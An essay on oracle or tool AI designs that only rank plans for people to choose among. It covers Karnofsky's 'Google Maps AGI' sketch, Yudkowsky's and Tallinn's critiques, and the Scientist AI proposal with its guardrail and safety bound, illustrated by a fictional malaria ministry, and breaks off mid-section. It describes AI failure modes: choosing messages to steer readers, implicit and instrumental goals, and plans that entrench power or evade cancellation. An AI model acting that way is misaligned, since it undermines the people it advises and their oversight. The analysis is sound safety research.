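# Oracle AI that ranks options and leaves the choice to people

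## What is the proposal, and how would it work?

Oracle AI that ranks options is a proposed design for a superintelligent computer system that only advises people. When someone asks it a question, the system searches for plans, forecasts the results of each, and displays a short ranked list. People then choose a plan, ask for others, or reject them all, and they carry out any plan they choose themselves. Supporters hope to get most of the benefits of a superintelligence while leaving the decisions, and the values behind them, to people.

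### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. Breadth matters because, as Wilks (2019) notes, computers have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess, and nobody considers a fast calculator intelligent.

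An oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only through the answers it gives. *Oracle AI*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, credits Bostrom with the name. The definition says "intended" because no computer can avoid all other effects. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room.

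"Tool AI" is a term from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for software that computes and displays scored options but has no instruction to carry them out. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) describes both tools and agents as two-step procedures. Both first calculate, from a fixed body of data, which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent carries out the action.

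That account of agents is a little too narrow, because it leaves out systems that act through words. An agent is better defined as a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world. A program that only prints text is still an agent if it chooses its sentences based on what they will lead readers to do.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides possible systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, describes a genie as a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly for very long-range ends. An oracle asked about malaria would describe how to get rid of the disease. A genie would get rid of it on command, and a sovereign with ongoing responsibility for public health might start without being asked. The categories can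 overlap, since a genie that described what it was about to do and let people veto it would be much like an oracle, except that the machine would also do the work. Bostrom also thinks each kind could more or less emulate the others, so the division concerns how people keep control and has little to do with how much the systems can achieve.

Tools are a fourth kind of system in Bostrom's book. A reader commenting on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 16*, quotes his definition: "A system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour." This category can overlap with the others because "tool" describes what goes on inside a system, while "oracle" describes the channel through which a system affects the world. An oracle could be a tool, or it could be an agent that its builders have confined to answering questions. Karnofsky wanted a tool, and people disagree most over whether anyone can build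 a superintelligent one.

### One full cycle

Suppose the health ministry of a country with year-round malaria asks how to end transmission within ten years. (The country is fictional, as are the plans and numbers below.) The cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The system turns the ministry's sentence into a test that a forecast can pass or fail, e.g. no locally caught case from year ten onward.
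2. It generates candidate plans, perhaps millions of them, most of which no person will ever see.
3. For each plan it produces a simulated outcome, which is its forecast of what would follow if the ministry carried the plan out.
4. It gives each simulated outcome a ranking score, the number by which it will sort the plans.
5. It sorts the plans and drops all but a few.
6. It displays those few with their forecasts. This is the option list.
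7. At the choice step, a minister (or a cabinet, or a parliament) picks one option, asks for others or rejects them all.
8. People carry out the chosen plan with their own staff, money and legal powers.

In this case, the ministry sees eight plans. Each plan's score is its forecast chance of success in percentage points, minus one point for every $100 million it costs.

| Plan | Chance of ending transmission | Cost | Ranking score |
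|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drive in the main malaria-carrying mosquito | 81% | $0.3bn | 78 |
| Vaccination, mass drug treatment and nets nationwide | 74% | $1.9bn | 55 |
| Seasonal drug treatment and screened houses | 66% | $1.4bn | 52 |
| Yearly antibody injections in high-risk districts | 57% | $1.2bn | 45 |
| New insecticide nets and indoor spraying | 47% | $0.8bn | 39 |
| Treatment of mosquito breeding sites | 38% | $0.6bn | 32 |
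| Village health workers who test every fever | 35% | $0.5bn | 30 |
| The present programme with reliable supplies | 12% | $0.2bn | 10 |

The top-ranked plan uses a gene drive, an engineered gene that spreads through wild mosquitoes because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. The plan is cheap because the mosquitoes spread the gene themselves. They also fly across borders, which the score doesn't measure. A minister who notices this can add a constraint against anything that spreads into neighbouring countries and run the cycle again, which removes the gene drive from the list.

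Even this small table depends on decisions that perhaps nobody at the ministry remembers making. One is how to weigh money against percentage points. If every $100 million of spending lowers a plan's score by two points instead of one, seasonal treatment with screened houses (38) overtakes the nationwide package (36), even though the forecasts are the same. Another is how varied the list should be. A strict sort of a million candidates would probably fill all eight places with gene drives that differ only in where the release starts, so step 5 needs a rule that groups similar plans and shows the best of each group.

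### Karnofsky's program

The design exists in something close to code. In May 2011 Karnofsky had a phone conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The two kept arguing by email for another six weeks. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, set out the exchange. Karnofsky's first sketch, on 13 May, had two lines: one computed a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other printed it. A fuller version followed on 18 May under the name "Google Maps AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is software that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks people can.) It begins with the request:

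`utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());`

This line turns the user's request into a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Karnofsky requires only that it interpret what a speaker wants about as well as a person would. That is harder than it sounds, because the ministry asked about malaria without mentioning cost or the neighbours, and the rule must still give weight to each. A human adviser would ask the ministry how much they matter, whereas Karnofsky relies on the user to look at the result and correct the request.

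`foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {`

Here the program starts to go through every possible action, from a list that Karnofsky takes as fixed. That list would be too long for anyone to write down. If the ministry must choose one of four measures for each of 50 districts, it has 4^50 possible plans, or about 10^30. At a billion forecasts a second, the program would need about 40 trillion years to go through them. A working system therefore needs a plan generator that proposes promising candidates and skips the rest, and much of the system's intelligence would be in that generator.

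The same line assumes that an "action" is something the ministry could do, rather than something the program could say. Grace shows why this matters with a program that looks for ways to make paperclips. If it searches over plans, it ranks an effective plan that sounds terrible above a persuasive plan that yields fewer paperclips. If it searches over sentences to show its user, persuasive sentences rank higher because they can lead the user to make more paperclips.

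`$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);`

The predictor is the part of the system that turns a question or a plan into probabilities of what is true or will happen. Karnofsky thought it was the only function that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and imagined it getting from data to predictions the way people do, but on much better hardware. The data stay fixed, so the program never runs experiments. If more data would help, Karnofsky would have it print what to collect and why, and perhaps let it make a few safe, pre-approved queries itself.

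The sketch assumes that computing a forecast doesn't affect the rest of the world. When Karnofsky asked which function was worrying, Tallinn named the forecasting function, and later called it "a rug" with all the potential issues underneath. That complaint seems fair, since the sketch puts nearly everything difficult about superintelligence inside a single function call. It is also unclear which future the function predicts. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion thread, asks whether it predicts what happens if people carry out the plan or what happens if the computer outputs it, and the two can differ.

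`$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);`

The next step is to give the outcome a ranking score. A forecast of a ten-year campaign is a range of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and the program leaves open how to reduce them to one number. The usual method is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This gives a coin flip between triumph and disaster the same score as a guaranteed result halfway between them in utility, which a health minister may not accept.

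`if ($utility > $leading_utility) { $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }`

The program keeps the highest-scoring plan so far and discards the others. This assumes that the scores are accurate enough for the top plan to be the best. Because the test is "greater than", the program keeps the earlier plan when two scores tie. With a small change, it could produce a ranked list of options by storing every plan with its score and sorting the plans at the end.

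`report($leading_action);`

The last line displays the winner. Karnofsky wanted an interface that breaks a plan into its parts and shows predictions for different dates and under different conditions. It assumes that people can follow what they see. It is also the line that makes the program a tool. Replace it with a command that carries the plan out, and the rest of the code can stay as it is. (Tallinn's reply was that someone could just as easily wrap the whole thing in a loop that acts on its answers.)

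Almost everything around the predictor is what programmers now call a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a predictor repeatedly and uses the answers. In Karnofsky's picture, the predictor is the powerful part of the system but doesn't control how its output is used. The code that controls this is short enough for a person to read in a minute.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal was already familiar by 2008, when Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, wrote that people occasionally suggested a superintelligence that answers questions instead of acting. They usually added that it would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need goals to decide how to think.

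Karnofsky drew the idea from ordinary software. He told Tallinn on the phone that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after various actions, its builders can have it report the results without acting on them. In an email a few days later, he compared this to Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the program suggests a route, with a map to help the driver understand it, but doesn't drive the car. The driver can insist on a certain road, or notice that the destination was wrong and enter another.

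Karnofsky took the comparison further in the 2012 essay, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Google Maps scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. Nothing would lead it to trick anyone, since no overall quantity drives its behaviour. Karnofsky thought practically all software worked this way, so people should expect AGI to do the same by default.

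Tallinn never accepted this. Near the end of their exchange, he broke Karnofsky's position into a chain of claims: that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He put the probability of the whole chain at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after weighing further evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Developments since then have supported Tallinn's doubt that tools would be the default. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and offers a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as an alternative. The companies' focus on agents doesn't settle Karnofsky's other claim, that a tool is possible.

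Academic philosophers took up the subject in June 2012, when *Minds and Machines* published *Thinking inside the box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. They define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, review methods of controlling one, and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Karnofsky objected that the paper treats an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, which is different from a tool. Bostrom then discussed oracles and tools separately in his 2014 book.

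The most recent versions focus on what people see. In *Artificial Static Place Intelligence* (2025), the pseudonymous forum writer ank proposed replacing the superintelligent agent with a superintelligent place, a simulated world that people enter and in which they are the only agents. Someone could step in front of a car in the digital Earth and open their eyes unharmed in the physical one. In a related proposal, ank gives the AI only advisory powers, which include building read-only simulations of possible futures for people to look around in before they choose. Both proposals are sketches with little detail on how to build the simulator, but the display they describe would be much richer than a table of eight rows.

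### What supporters expect to gain

The clearest benefit is that a bad plan has no effect until somebody acts on it. Karnofsky argued that if a program considers and scores actions before it executes any, a programmer can replace the execution step with instructions to display them. Karnofsky found it intuitive that intelligence always has these separable steps, but was not highly confident of it.

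People could also inspect the system's reasoning and predictions, and Karnofsky expected that they could do so without having to fear that it was misleading them on purpose. They could also test values by giving the system a proposed utility function and seeing which plans rank highest, which would teach them something about the function before any agent acts on it. How much of the reasoning they could see depends on the predictor. A ministry can check that 81 minus 3 is 78, but finding out where the 81 came from is harder if the predictor is a large neural network, and the program's `report` line provides only the consequences of a plan, broken down in a helpful way.

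Karnofsky's broader complaint against autonomous superintelligence was that complicated plans tend to fail without feedback, and that switching on an all-powerful agent risks everything on an untested theory. If people make the choice, they can delay it for as long as they like to gather feedback. The ministry could spend two years on field trials and talks with its neighbours, then ask the oracle again with new data.

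Finally, the builders might not have to solve ethics first. An agent that reshapes the world needs the right values before it starts, whereas an oracle could leave the values to its users. In *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, Armstrong argues that even Hitler and Gandhi could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. One reader replied with questions that an oracle would have to refuse, such as how to engineer a deadly bioweapon. Armstrong granted that Hitler and Gandhi would each want the other's oracle to leave certain questions unanswered, but held that they would want much the same from their own. A ranking oracle, however, can't leave all the values to its users, because the order of its list already depends on values. People supply the request and make the final choice, but the ranking relies on a trade-off set in `construct_utility_function`,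 which treated $100 million as worth one percentage point.

### Variants of the design

The proposals differ on who writes the options. In Karnofsky's full program, the machine works through a list of actions, but the two-line sketch from five days earlier takes a single hypothetical action as its input, so a person has to think of the plan. Grace describes a similar tool, which takes a description of what someone intends to do and tries to describe the major consequences. With a system like that, the ministry's staff would draft the eight plans and the machine would supply only the forecasts. This is easier to keep track of, but it gives up a lot, because a gene drive won't appear among the options unless someone at the ministry thinks of it. In personal notes posted to a forum, Eli describes a system that generates the plans itself. A user names a goal, and a simulator uses a separate model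 of human beings to help generate plans conditional on reaching it. A display then shows the plans and their outcomes.

The proposals also differ in how many options people see. The 2011 program reports only one. The 2012 essay adds the other high-scoring actions, and cites IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which could show its top candidate answers with a score for each. Bostrom's chapter has a similar idea. According to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 10* (2020), a reader's digest, an oracle could respond to an open-ended question by ranking the possible truthful answers. People shown one option can only accept or reject it, while nobody will read to the end of a list of several hundred, so its order will largely determine what they choose. The figure of eight is a guess at how many options a cabinet could discuss in an afternoon.

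The last difference is whether the system recommends anything. pedrochaves and colleagues report a classification by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, that distinguishes an advisor, which answers what people ought to do, a question-answerer, which answers whatever someone asks it, and a predictor, which only gives probabilities for future data. An advisor would tell the ministry to release the mosquitoes. A bare predictor would give the odds for any plan the ministry named and leave the comparison to others. The sorted list lies in between, because it makes no explicit recommendation but still puts one plan first. A simpler version leaves the table unranked and lets the ministry sort it by cost, speed or expected deaths. That works well enough for eight plans, but the system still needs a ranking score to pick those eight out of a million.

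## Can a system find the best plans without having goals of its own?

Karnofsky thought a system could find the best plans without having goals of its own, because predicting what an action would do is a separate step from doing it. In 2011 emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky argued that a computer comparing actions has to estimate the consequences of each without performing any of them, as people do when they consider an action and decide against it. A program can therefore stop once it has made the estimates. Karnofsky saw no function in the sketch of the program that could acquire extra hardware, rewrite the program or build another AI. The program might suggest such steps in its report, but it couldn't take them.

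He compared this with arithmetic. Once people had worked out how to make computers calculate, computers surpassed them almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. If people understood equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program that too. By this argument, the resulting program would forecast far better than any person and, like a pocket calculator, have no desires.

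The sketch does contain a goal of a sort, since its loop keeps whichever plan has the highest utility, but that goal comes from the question. When the ministry asks about malaria, `utility_function` holds a rule about malaria, and the rule disappears when the run ends. The program also isn't an agent, since it prints the top plan whether or not anyone will act on it. The argument seems sound for the program as written, but nobody can run that program because most of its functions are named without any code behind them.

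### What the sketch leaves out

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, listed four parts the program needs that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they work: a way to grasp what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good plans without trying every possible action, and a way to explain the result.

Karnofsky's sketch has no planner because its loop tries every option, which Google Maps does not do. Yudkowsky would start a program like Google Maps from A* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial routes first. It judges each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If that is too slow, a programmer can give the estimate extra weight. The search then finishes sooner, but it only guarantees a route within a known factor of the best one, and which route it returns depends on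 the details of the algorithm.

Finding the best plan would be hard even with perfect forecasts. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but Yudkowsky says it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. That program still doesn't find the shortest solution to each one. A planner for open-ended problems will fall further short of the best plan, so its answers will depend on both the goal and the kinds of plan its method finds easily.

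Suppose the ministry's oracle generates candidates by varying programmes that other countries have already run. It will propose many combinations of nets, sprays and drug campaigns, but might never reach a gene drive. A generator that starts from laboratory research could fill the list with gene drives, even with the same scoring rule. The ministry therefore can't work out what the oracle will recommend from the goal alone, although this doesn't give the oracle a goal of its own.

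Yudkowsky also doubted that the predictor could be a copy of human forecasting on faster hardware, as Karnofsky imagined. People don't find 20-move solutions to a Rubik's Cube unaided. They got them by studying the cube's structure and writing software that works differently from a brain, and an oracle that does better than people would also need to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky conceded that people manage this without modifying themselves, and he thought a superhuman oracle that never improves itself was unlikely but not impossible. Even without self-improvement, a predictor that writes and runs programs does much more than a formula that takes an action and returns a number.

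Explaining the result can bring in a goal that nobody intended. "Describe the consequences to the user" sounds harmless in English. Yudkowsky asked what it would look like as mathematics, and suggested something like an instruction to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. Let m be the message, B(m) what the user believes after reading it, and W(m) what then happens in the world. The instruction becomes:

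`choose m to maximise the expected match between B(m) and W(m)`

The message affects both terms, so it can improve the match either by correcting the reader's beliefs or by leading the reader to do something that makes the message true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

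Other scoring rules also have faults. Scoring messages by how well things turn out rewards useful falsehoods, and a program that scores them by the user's happiness may persuade the user to take drugs.

The ministry's table avoids this problem as long as the program only prints stored numbers in a fixed template, because it isn't choosing between messages. But a minister who doesn't understand a row gets no further help, so somebody will ask for clearer explanations. If the developers improve the explanations by rewarding whatever readers find convincing, the program will again select messages for their effects.

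### Tallinn's hard question

Tallinn said by phone that the main challenge was to make sure that calculating an answer is safe and doesn't, for example, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check it. In a later email he described two ways a system could have goals even if nobody designed it to pursue any. An oracle may have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. It may also have instrumental goals, which serve some other purpose, because nearly every AI system includes subroutines explicitly designed to maximise something. Tallinn thought a safe system would have to settle for "enough", both as a whole and in each subroutine, and have little contact with its surroundings. He expected this to be difficult, partly because a program that maximises is simpler to write than one that stops at enough.

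He then proposed that people who think their oracle is safe test this by asking what it would do with a really hard question. His examples were whether a given program ever halts and whether P equals NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Tallinn said that the oracle obviously prefers a future in which it has the answer, has powerful parts working towards that future, and may know the laws of physics better than its designers. The designers should therefore be able to name the mechanism that prevents harmful side effects.

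Karnofsky replied that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. He wrote that people from the Singularity Institute had repeatedly made the argument to him, but it had only made sense to him for a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data.

The halting question is a good choice because no general method can settle it for every program, so there will always be cases where more computing time might help. But a fixed program with a time limit can pass the test. It works until the limit, prints "unknown" and stops, without comparing futures with and without more processors. Tallinn assumes that the oracle prefers an answer, which is what he needed to show. The test becomes much harder if the oracle can rent servers, run code it has written or order new data. Getting more of these is then one of the possible plans, and it would score well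 for almost any hard question.

Karnofsky was partly right. A program with fixed code and data can't acquire resources or improve itself if it contains no instruction that does either. It can still search unevenly, misinterpret the request, or mislead its users if it picks messages by their effects. Tallinn answered that any program at or above human level would identify reprogramming itself, or writing another AI, as a useful step, so there had to be a clear obstacle to stop it. The obstacle in the fixed program is that it only adds such a step to its list of candidate plans.

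Karnofsky and Tallinn were mostly discussing a predictor that people write themselves, but developers now train neural networks instead. A trained network can be as fixed as Karnofsky's program when it answers the ministry, but training has already adjusted it repeatedly towards whatever scored well, which could include goal-seeking. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They argue that a network trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives. Training on people's ratings adds to the problem by rewarding answers for their effect on the rater.

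### An oracle that ignores its own effects

One remedy is to ask the oracle for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Scientist AI, suggests this approach, drawing on earlier work by Armstrong and O'Rorke. An oracle that forecasts an election this way has no incentive to pick a number for its effect on voters, since no voter sees the number in the imagined world.

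The drawback is that the oracle no longer forecasts what will actually happen once people read its list. If donors read the ministry's list and pledge money because the nationwide package has a 74% chance, its real chance goes up, but the forecast doesn't include that increase. The oracle also can't warn that publishing the list will alarm a neighbouring country.

How the question describes the plan also matters. In a world where nobody has read the oracle's advice, a ministry that releases gene-drive mosquitoes presumably has some other reason, perhaps a terrible epidemic. A predictor that treats the release as evidence of an epidemic would give a gloomier forecast. The question therefore has to describe the release as an intervention from outside, so that the predictor forecasts its effects regardless of why the ministry did it.

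Another problem arises if the imagined world contradicts what the system has learned. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so training can't favour one answer over another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this freedom to give any answer as dangerous, because a system with a hidden goal could use it to influence people. It proposes rejecting contradictory questions and having a second copy of the system judge whether showing an answer would do harm. To judge that, the second copy has to model the effects of showing the answer, which the first copy ignores.

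The predictor in the 2026 design, by contrast, forecasts the effects of its own answers, and safety is supposed to come from how developers train it. Performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts, becomes a problem for the scaffold.

### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a predictor without goals. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, some means of acting, and goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that has only learned to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, unless it gives double weight to a particular class. The Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and it acts only by giving probabilities. It also has no memory between questions,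 so it can't pursue anything across them.

The design starts with the training data, where developers would mark each record as a fact or as a claim that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues reserve the fact label for direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements. Nearly everything else is labeled as a claim, with its source and date. Their example is a Flat Earth Society page which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The system learns that the society wrote this, and treats the acceleration as a hypothesis that is almost certainly false.

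In the ministry's case, a report that spraying halved malaria cases would enter the training data as a claim by its author. Training then requires the system to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the author wrote it. Pressure from a funder might be another. When the ministry later asks whether spraying works, the system should give the probability that it does, rather than a guess at what an expert would write.

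Developers then train the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from taking some starting beliefs, called the prior, and updating them on the data by the rules of probability. In symbols:

`P_n(statement) = P_0(statement | D_n)`

A theory gains weight if it made the data likely, and the prior gives more weight to theories with short descriptions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this preference to argue against hidden agents. Ten extra bits of instructions for an agent divide a theory's prior probability by 2^10, or 1,024, and a scheming agent would probably need many more bits.

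The training loss is zero only when all the predictor's answers match the posterior. Once developers have set the prior and the data, each consistent question has one correct answer, so the ideal predictor can't choose a different answer because of the effects it would have. A real predictor would only approximate this ideal. To help it, a companion network called the Explainer generates statements relevant to a question, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them and averages over the results. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "honest" even when it is wrong, as long as its errors come from the data, the prior or limited computing power.

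The most important rule for keeping the system from having its own goals is that training must never reward an answer for its effects. Developers may penalise the predictor for giving the wrong probability of an epidemic, but may not reward it because its answers prevented one. They also must not choose between saved versions of the network by checking which did more good after release. Observations made after release can go into a later model's dataset as ordinary records.

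Bengio and colleagues also formalise this rule as consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are interchangeable according to the prior, swapping them must make no difference to training. They illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting that a step right is likely when the number is below 10 and that a step left is likely when it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this because left and right are mirror images here. Any pull it exerts at 5 must come with an equal and opposite pull at −5, but steering towards 10 requires a pull to the right at both.

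The same condition allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained predictor will make asymmetric errors.

Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. People name a harmful event in advance, and the predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose the ministry names the spread of an engineered gene into a country that hasn't agreed to it. If releasing the option list raises the probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold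 of 0.5 would withhold the list.

This makes sense only if withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Malaria looks like such a case, because people die of it every year that the ministry waits.

### The safety bound

Even with honest training, chance might produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a fixed limit over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training has produced one:

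`P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell`

R_shell and C_bad are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands with about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell throughout training, and so is the average over all bands. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training. The theorem is reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think both numbers are small.

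The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues consider using the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

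They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A network with one mistaken idea of what counts as harm could misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the share would then be closer to one in 100. Similarly, the paper's appendix allows that its estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can break down if the harmful errors happen to lie in directions where predictors vary a lot with little change in their loss.

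Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. In practice, neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

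The argument also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, and that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee that safety, because many acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result. Much of the system also remains to be designed. The paper sets requirements for marking claims and facts but has no finished algorithm for doing so.

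Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, if the data contain almost nothing about how gene drives behave in the wild, even the exact posterior may be wrong about them, and a perfect predictor would make the same error. The guarantee also excludes misuse, questions designed to trick the system, interactions between predictors, and agents that use the predictor as a component.

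Bengio and colleagues answer several objections to their argument, including that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that this would need a training signal from the world after release, and their training has none. That seems right for a single training run but is less clear over several generations, because a company that keeps whichever design sold best is selecting predictors by their effects, even if no individual run does so.

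Another objection is that a network might develop an internal optimiser with aims of its own, even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. The reply is that such an optimiser could do serious harm only through coordinated errors, which should be rare. This reply depends on R_shell and C_bad being small, so anyone who doubts that they are has little reason to accept it.

It is also uncertain whether the system can learn to treat statements as facts in areas such as politics or history, where almost all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one underlying fact can explain many claims, which makes for a simpler theory than explaining each claim separately. They present this as a premise that experiments should test.

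The hardest objection comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The Explainer helps because it must write out the statements behind a forecast, and the predictor must score each one. It could still miss knowledge that the network can't put into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem. Their fallback argument is that a hidden optimiser would still have to make the coordinated errors that the bound treats as rare.

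In 2012 Yudkowsky offered to point out the vague parts of any specification someone showed him. The vague parts of this paper's specification are easy to find because many of them are labeled as assumptions. The paper gives a mathematical account of the world model, which Karnofsky's sketch lacked, but it doesn't specify how to find good plans.

### Plans from an agent-like search

A predictor without goals can still be part of a system that returns plans from a goal-directed search. An ordinary search program could generate plans and use the predictor to score them, or the scaffold code around the predictor could get plans from an agent and use the predictor to check them. Bengio and colleagues allow for this arrangement, and say that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor isn't. They would put any agency the system needs into scaffold code that people can inspect.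 A short loop is easier to inspect than a planner that is itself a large neural network.

The ministry might also try to do without a separate planner by asking the predictor what a brilliant malaria strategist would propose. An honest predictor would describe the plan the strategist would probably write. That plan would reflect the strategist's aims, including any the ministry doesn't share.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even if nobody gave the system a reward. Picking plans that are likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search can also find loopholes in them. This is a serious concession for an oracle that ranks options, because its whole purpose is to answer requests for plans.

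The ministry's question shows how this could happen even if no part of the machine has a goal. A ten-year plan fails if the next government cancels it in year four, so, other things being equal, it has a better chance if it also makes cancellation difficult, perhaps by committing the country's health budget in a treaty or moving the programme beyond parliament's reach. A search that scores plans only on ending transmission will tend to favour such additions. An agent would seek power to protect its project for the same reason, but here the ministry's own staff would carry out the steps.

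A guardrail could catch this if someone had named the right harm. Bengio and colleagues give one example, a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, who may be a third party. The ministry could add a similar event to its own checks, but it would have to think of it first. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the harmful event a very difficult question and leave it to people.

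The strongest planners may well come from the kind of training that the Scientist AI design rules out for its predictor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, suggests that developers could get around a shortage of good training data by using data that AI systems generate through reinforcement learning and by acting in simulations and the real world. The report also mentions systems that already run tournaments between hypotheses from several AI agents to find new uses for existing drugs. A similar tournament could generate malaria plans.

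The ministry's oracle could combine a planner of this kind with a separately trained predictor. But if the planner learns from which plans rank highly, it will also learn where the predictor makes mistakes, and the 2026 bound doesn't cover questions designed to exploit those mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. By that standard, a ministry with a superintelligent planner would need a superintelligent predictor.

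## How much of the decision does the human's choice carry?

However the oracle finds its plans, the minister has eight rows to read and a decision to make. Supporters of the design rely heavily on that decision, but it is hard to say what it contributes. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who decides to build an oracle should understand, on a technical level, what people gain by routing its plans through a human. He had thought a good deal about what happens when a person "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but admitted he had made little progress in describing it precisely. Some parts of the answer are easy to calculate, though they don't all support the same conclusion.

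### Counting the choice in bits

One approach is to ask how much of the narrowing-down the person does. Yudkowsky proposed a suitable measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based on how small a target a process hits relative to the space of possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives it as the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The result is in bits, and each bit halves the number of outcomes left. Getting the best of eight outcomes takes 3 bits. Getting the second-best takes 2, because two of the eight are at least that good.

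Suppose the ministry's oracle starts from 2^40 candidate plans, or about 1.1 trillion. Picking one of them takes 40 bits, which divide as follows:

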